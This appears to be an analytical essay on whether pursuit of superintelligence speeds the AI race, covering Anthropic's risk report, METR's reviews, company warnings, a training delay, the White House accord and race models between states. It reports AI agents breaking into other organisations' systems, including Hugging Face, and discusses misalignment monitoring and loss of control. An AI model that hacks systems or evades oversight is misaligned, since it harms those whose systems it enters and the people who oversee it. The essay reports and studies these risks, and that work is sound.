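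Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, so its argument depends heavily on the misalignment being absent.

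METR staff assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

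The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as either hostile to Anthropic or unduly influenced by it.

METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the dangers of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its previous risk report.

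A company that is safe mainly because its models are limited becomes less safe as they improve, and METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. This would be expected from the argument about safety readiness when capabilities outrun safety research. But companies also have a reason to improve their models because customers pay for more capable ones, so METR's review can't show whether the goal of building superintelligence is responsible.

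### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that the industry was going too fast, but gave different reasons.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He describes a night in mid-2023 when early results from a project on reasoning models persuaded him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. They stayed at the office wondering how to alert people. If OpenAI builds superintelligence, it will have done so deliberately.

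Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Pachocki's view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that enforcing safety standards would take international coordination. Mowshowitz also reports Pachocki's view that researchers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards AI that improves itself.

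OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is among the clearest signs of a goal beyond ordinary sales. On the day the essay appeared, the company announced that it had built an automated research intern, meeting the deadline Altman had set the previous October. The deadline was part of that plan, though drug companies might well pay for a research intern too. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI also reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday.

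Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, said he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Coxon, Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). He also forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

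Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Curi and colleagues also quote Hubinger as believing that Anthropic is trying its best.

Coxon blames the conviction that the company must win because the others can't be trusted, which a company could hold even if it had no customers. He had worked at both companies, so his evidence is better than an outsider's, but it is still one person's reading of his colleagues' motives. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but chose to stay.

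In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more emphasis on money, warning that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers worse. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

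Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can do these things, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He assumes, as Bostrom does in describing a safety windfall, that extra time helps most when researchers have capable models to study.

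Amodei's explanation and Coxon's lead to different remedies. If commercial incentives are the main problem, a law that binds every company could remove much of it. If developers hurry because they distrust each other with superintelligence, they might hurry even without customers, and would need to see what their rivals were doing before they slowed down. Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives some support to both explanations. He says that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Amodei doesn't put it that way, and denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

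### What Anthropic gave up

That second essay, published on 30 November, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would be longer if progress was too slow. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

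Finally, Anthropic will try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Pausing releases reduces Anthropic's revenue, but its researchers can still use the models. The waiting period slows research somewhat but need not reduce sales. It is therefore the better test of how much Anthropic cares about reaching superintelligence first, though two weeks is a small sacrifice.

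In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days in the group's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses about one day of progress for every two or three weeks it waits to start the training run.

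The waiting period does better. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are all medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

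*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks could be half of a three-month lead, which is a lot for Anthropic to risk, and still gain the world only a few days. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

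Olle Häggström was much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then gain at most 84 days, and only if there were no progress during the waits. Lifland's lower figures are more realistic, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic offers the longer waits only if its rivals must accept them too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever the others do.

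Outsiders also can't easily check whether the delay was a real sacrifice. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on later stages of their training. Another thought that someone inside would expose a fake pause. The staff moves are more convincing evidence of a sacrifice, because engineers working on security aren't building the next model.

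Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days before it announced the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This seems to contradict the idea that markets force companies to hurry, but Nolan mentions that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and these may have excited investors more than the delay did. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay wouldn't matter.

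OpenAI has also shown some restraint. It paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman delayed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the same day as these reports, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

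### An accord without a speed limit

The companies' main joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026) sets out its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- **Internal controls** track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
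- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Three of the layers are meant to check the first, which depends on the company's own idea of adequate control. The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, controls of this kind help much less without a common speed limit. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

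The accord's ban on unintended hacking responds to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, so unintended hacking isn't confined to companies that say they want superintelligence. The accord leaves out Safe Superintelligence and every Chinese developer.

The Chinese developers matter because the American government sees itself as racing China. Three weeks before the accord, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Bessent was worried about China pulling ahead in AI generally, and a government could have the same worry about AI that falls well short of superintelligence. That worry would be a reason to leave a speed limit out of the accord even if every signatory wanted one.

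### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Companies that warn about their own products invite suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic. They would have the government make every company adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has, at a time when Anthropic is winning. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares.

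Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. The banking supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent have legal authority. Karpf expects that evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people who have the same skills and earn perhaps five times as much, and that many would apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Another critic he quotes, SE Gyges, says Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

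METR's reviews are some evidence against capture, since a captured auditor would be unlikely to have called its host's main safety argument far from adequate. But Karpf worries about what happens over several years, and METR has only just begun to work this way. Anthropic could also end the arrangement after a sufficiently damaging report.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, raised a simpler objection, that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. This suggests judging the companies' warnings by which laws they support. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. That would restrict Anthropic too, though it might restrict a smaller rival more.

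A warning can be true even if the company giving it is self-interested. That self-interest may also strengthen the commercial explanation for the race. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf mentions that the company boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. A market that large would require AI to do a large share of all paid work. At that scale, a company that cared only about profit would want nearly the same technology as one that wanted superintelligence for its own sake.

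### What AI researchers think about speed

The people who resign or write essays may not be typical of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

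About 35% of the researchers preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects, which removes the fear of falling behind. Most still did not want to slow down, so rivalry can't be the only reason the field moves quickly. However, only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and many may have changed their minds since, as Amodei says he did.

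For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

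Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Doing so would be some evidence of deliberate pursuit of superintelligence. But the interviewers chose whom to approach, and 25 people are too few to show how common these opinions are in the field.

### Cases without a comparison group

Measuring the effect of having superintelligence as a goal would require comparing developers that have it with developers that don't but have similar models, money and rivals. No such comparison group exists. The closest available test is Meta, which adopted the goal in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute's safety grade for Meta rose from F in December 2024 to D a year later, but the grade for OpenAI, which already had the goal, rose by about as much, from D+ to C+. The institute also changed its methods and panel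 during that year. The grades give no sign that adopting the goal made Meta less careful, but only a large effect would show up in them.

Single cases are more useful for testing claims about what is possible. Anthropic's delay shows that a frontier company can postpone a training run without its share price collapsing. Cases from other industries show that commercial pressure can make companies neglect safety even when no one is aiming at superintelligence. Boeing decided in 2011 to update its old 737 because it feared losing a large customer to Airbus. Two of the new planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the crashes.

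Investigators could trace the reasons in that case, as in the Uber crash, because they had access to the company's documents and staff. Nobody outside OpenAI has had comparable access to find out why it tested o3 so quickly, and the account of Anthropic's reasons for its delay comes mainly from Amodei. Evaluators working inside the companies could record, at the time, why a company shortened a test or postponed a model. Those records would support the commercial explanation if they showed managers worrying about a rival's next product, and Coxon's if they showed managers fearing that someone else would reach superintelligence first.

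## Whether careful or dedicated groups make the outcome safer

If customers and rivals make developers hurry, a group with no customers might be able to take its time. That was the idea behind Safe Superintelligence (SSI). A group that expects to build superintelligence could also lower the risk by choosing a safer design, setting a good example for its rivals, or finishing before a less careful group does.

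### A group with nothing to sell

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to improve its AI's capabilities as quickly as it could while keeping safety ahead at every stage. SSI had no launch date, so it lacked one reason to stop testing before its AI was safe. But its founders didn't explain how they would know whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind.

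They also didn't explain how their investors would earn a return, as Fortune noted at the time. In November 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked SSI's chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, how the company would make money. Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself. By August 2026, some investors were pressing for progress towards a product, according to Globes. Sutskever had earlier refused an offer from Meta to buy SSI, which was then raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. SSI's freedom from commercial pressure therefore depends a good deal on Sutskever's willingness to refuse investors and buyers.

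SSI is still in the race even though it has no customers. Patel said OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total by then. Sutskever answered that rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and split the rest between many projects, so the gap in computing power for research is smaller than it looks. Still, Dina reported that SSI was planning to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, which it would have less need to do if it didn't care about its rivals' pace.

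The main drawback of working in private is that nobody else can find the faults. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and saw no reason why superintelligence would be different. One difference is that engineers survive to study a plane crash, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to correct it. But that danger is also a reason to release weaker models first, while the failures are still survivable.

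Sutskever has moved towards this view. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe" and added that even then he would release it gradually. He now thought it more important for people to see powerful AI early, because even most AI researchers can't imagine it until they see it. He also predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful. The warnings and delays of late 2026 give that prediction some support, but they came from companies whose models the public could already use.

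Outsiders know much less about SSI than about those companies. It didn't sign the White House accord, and the Future of Life Institute's safety index doesn't grade it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties wouldn't apply to a company with no sales, however capable its models were.

Testing before release may also matter less for the AI Sutskever wants to build. He described it to Patel as something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, which would know little at first and learn each job after release. Globes reported in August that SSI's first model might update its parameters while reading a document, and that an investor expected a launch within days. Nobody can fully test such a model before release, because its later behaviour depends on what it learns from its users. Patel added that if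 many copies learned different jobs and then pooled what they had learned, the combined model could become superintelligent without doing any AI research. In that case the most dangerous stage would come after release, when SSI would face the same market as other AI companies.

### Choosing what kind of superintelligence to build

While a company that stumbles on superintelligence gets whatever its training produced, a group that plans for it can leave out some of the most dangerous features. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposes doing so in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which favours systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, over a general system that acts on its own. A superhuman diagnostic system doesn't need access to a bank account or the ability to design its successor. Suleyman's proposal resembles Drexler's AI services.

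Yoshua Bengio wants to remove goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that the data support:

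P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system could also act as a guard on AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to run a program on a hospital's network. Under one theory, which has a weight of 90%, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a weight of 10%, it is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%. If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guard blocks the program, even though the risk is below the limit under the more likely theory.

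People can easily turn a good predictor such as Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could write a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would make a company richest, then carries out that action. Scientist AI would then be safe only if its owner kept the safeguard switched on. Bengio set up LawZero in 2025 to develop the design, and its non-profit status removes one reason to switch the safeguard off, which is to make more money.

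Sutskever would like AI to care about all sentient life, partly because he expects AI to be sentient itself and thinks this goal may be easier to instil than care for humans alone. Patel objected that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, so humans would be a tiny minority of the beings that such a system cared about. A superintelligence might treat people kindly and still make all the important decisions, in which case humans would have lost control in a lasting way. In the same interview, Sutskever suggested capping the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

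All these limits make a system less useful to somebody. A hospital, for example, may prefer one agent that diagnoses patients, orders drugs and manages the accounts over one that only diagnoses. Sutskever expects competition to favour specialists, since a company that has invested heavily in mastering litigation would be hard to catch up with. Patel replied that a company with a general learner could put copies of it to work on every job at once. The leading companies all sell general agents today, which looks more like Patel's prediction.

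Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. They don't seem to expect a company to keep such limits on its own. Developers who aim for superintelligence have a reason to discuss a limit in advance. But because the limit depends on everyone's agreement, it would protect people just as well if the developers were only trying to sell software.

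### Whether a careful leader changes its rivals

Anthropic calls its answer to competition a "race to the top". When a leading company adopts a good practice, its rivals look careless until they copy it, so the leader can improve the whole industry. To have this influence, the company needs models good enough that customers, researchers and governments pay attention to it.

Safety frameworks are the best example of one company's safety practices spreading to others. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the evaluators who later became METR were promoting the idea and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. But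 governments can more easily ask for something that one company has already done.

Companies can also copy bad practices from each other, such as the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does. They are more likely to copy a rival's published policy than an expensive precaution that customers never see.

A careful company that joins the race also adds a competitor. In Gan's model, extra competitors raise the chance of catastrophe, so the newcomer would have to improve the others' behaviour to offset the risk it adds. Its discoveries could also help its competitors. Sutskever told Patel that if one company worked out how to build an AI that learns as people do, the others would know it was possible and try to find out how.

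The history of these companies suggests that this drawback is real. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start SSI. Each new group may have been more careful than the last, but none persuaded its predecessor to stop, and all of them now compete for researchers and chips.

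### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

A developer can accept all this and still argue that staying out of the race would be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several careless companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A careful company then joins, with a 25% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The overall chance of catastrophe falls to 27.5% (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 20%).

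A small increase in everyone's risk can erase that benefit. If the newcomer's arrival makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by a tenth, to 33% and 22%, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over 30%, slightly higher than without the newcomer. A small group with a 5% chance of winning would lower the risk only from 30% to 29.5%, so a relative increase of less than 2% in everyone's risk would cancel the gain. SSI is closer to this position than Anthropic is, unless SSI has an idea that its larger rivals lack.

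The argument also appeals to almost every developer, since few people consider themselves careless. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A developer that mainly wants someone careful to win should be willing to do this, so the commitment is a good test of a company's motives. However, OpenAI left itself to judge which projects qualified.

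Simple mistakes are another difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their superintelligence is safe, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This partly supports the developers' argument, since nine other groups could still go ahead if one held back. But each new group, however well-meaning, adds another chance of a mistake.

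### Races between states

The "someone worse" is often China. A government can make its own companies slow down together, but not another country's. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety when that mattered most. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because in it a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions and still win.

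Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose a race between states, the race might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also doubt that an American government with a lead would use it to improve safety, given how little concern the Trump administration has shown about alignment. They add that if the government did build an obedient superintelligence, a president could use it to become a dictator.

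War is a danger partly because governments can count a rival's missiles but can't easily tell how capable its AI is, so both sides might expect to win. Each might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up fighting.

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely at present, because leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Leaders would be more willing to take that risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the United States is supposed to slow down and work on safety at that same point.

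Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If governments believe this, each has a strong reason to sabotage or attack a rival that is about to succeed. If they don't, they have much less reason to race. So the assumption that makes winning attractive also makes the race extremely dangerous. The argument is weaker if the advantage would be large but not decisive, as an economic lead might be, because a government could then want to win without expecting anyone to start a war over it.

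Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had doubted in *Against racing to AGI* that winning would let a country dominate the losers, partly because spies might steal the technology before the winner could use it. If so, a country could take all the risks of hurrying and get only a few months' lead.

A careful AI company could help without being the first to build superintelligence, by publishing its safety methods. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share solutions to the alignment problem even with rivals, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Publishing may be hard for SSI, where safety and capability research go together. When Patel asked about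 the principle that Sutskever thinks explains why people learn so efficiently, Sutskever said circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail.

### Whether China is racing

Evidence of a race is easier to find in the United States than in China. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They also see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that they would expect from a nuclear-style race.

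The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese AI race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government believes that regulation helps China. The United States has also acted inconsistently by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

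The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) mention that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Alibaba's plan for superintelligence to argue against a moratorium. But a company's ambitions aren't a national programme. Meta's letter on personal superintelligence doesn't prove that the American government is racing, and Alibaba has similar commercial reasons for announcing a large goal.

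The lack of public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. What China does may depend on what it thinks the United States is doing. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one, which would make the "someone worse will" argument true partly because Americans had believed it.

### When a state would gain by stopping

Katzke and Futerman think the race to build superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop as long as it believes the other will stop too. If each government would rather race whatever the other did, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither could rely on the other's promise to stop.

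Roussel and colleagues work out when each description applies. In their model, two states decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so W is how much better it is to win than to lose. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. A C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

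Racing makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, which measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When the states are equally capable, the formulas reduce to two conditions, with s = 0.85 as the chance of keeping control and B = (1 − s)/σ:

- **A state pauses if its rival pauses** when C is at least W(1 − e^−B)/[2(1 − s)] − 1.
- **It pauses even if its rival races** when C is at least sW(e^B − 1)/[2(1 − s)] − 1.

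These formulas give the following results:

| Two equal states | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

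A government that regards human extinction as ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore pause in all three cases, even if its rival kept racing. A smaller prize also makes pausing easier, as it does in the models of competing companies.

Getting both states to pause is harder when one is ahead. In the first case, a leader with a capability advantage of 0.2 pauses against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The follower pauses only when C is above about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. Americans who oppose a pause fear this situation, and in this model they are right to, unless China also thinks that losing control would be very bad.

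In the model, pausing is completely safe: a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence then works as intended. A real moratorium would give researchers more time but wouldn't guarantee that result, so the model overstates the benefit of pausing. Roussel and colleagues also leave out verification, allow each state only one decision, and treat each country as a single rational actor, although a president might care more about the next election than about a danger that seems ten years away.

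The result also depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be, rather than how bad it would really be. As evidence of growing concern, Roussel and colleagues cite an American poll in which 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But these trends can reverse. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the AI safety order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The model therefore shows that governments could stop racing, but it gives less reason to expect that they will stop soon.

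### Whether safety work can make things worse

The case for careful groups assumes that safety work helps. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, presents an argument that it does harm. If AI is certain to fail eventually, and safety measures only postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful, they make that failure worse. In the argument's analogy, a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she fell, so it would be kinder to refuse.

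Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which premise people would give up. The obvious one to reject is that failure is certain. If the chance of a serious failure stays at 1% a year, one will happen eventually. But if the chance starts at 2% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 4% (2% + 1% + 0.5% and so on).

They doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because safety measures depend on fallible people and each further step toward perfect reliability is harder than the last. Causing damage doesn't require such reliability. The yearly chance of failure might therefore fall for a while and then level off. But even if it stayed at 0.1% a year, the average wait for a failure would be 1,000 years, which is long enough for much else to change.

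Another questionable premise is that an early failure prevents a later one. Unlike a climber who falls, AI developers can carry on after a failure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some of its work, then released a more capable model in November. If developers carry on after small disasters, refusing to work on safety leads to both the small disasters and the large one. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that people learn from failures by saying they may learn too slowly. But slow learning also weakens their case, because an early accident does little good unless it makes people stop or change course.

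Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a more practical objection. He agrees that alignment research reduces the danger of AI escaping control, but thinks the greater danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who had it. A superintelligence might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", such as a cheap way to make a virus that kills most people. Safeguards in one company's model wouldn't prevent this for long. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone who wanted to make a pandemic virus.

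Alignment research makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method partly as safety research. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become an enormous success, which brought in the money and talent that now drive the race. Christiano defended the work in 2023. Without it, someone would probably have found another way to make chatbots polite, but perhaps not as soon.

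The objection applies most strongly to safety work that improves a product. Protecting a model from theft, or checking whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it, does much less for sales. A group such as SSI avoids the problem as long as it sells nothing, but its promise of safety has presumably helped it raise $7 billion, and much of that money will pay for capabilities research.

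Nielsen also doubts that one aligned superintelligence would be enough. Other groups would build their own, with different aims, unless the first group became powerful enough to stop them, and that much power would itself be dangerous. Sutskever told Patel that if the first several systems cared about sentient life, things could go well for quite some time. For the longer term, the only stable arrangement he could suggest was for people to become part AI through brain implants, and he said he didn't like that solution.

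Nielsen prefers strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies, for example by controlling the equipment used to make viruses. He says he doesn't know whether this would be enough. But such defences don't depend on a careful group winning the race, and they would offer some protection against a superintelligence that nobody meant to build.
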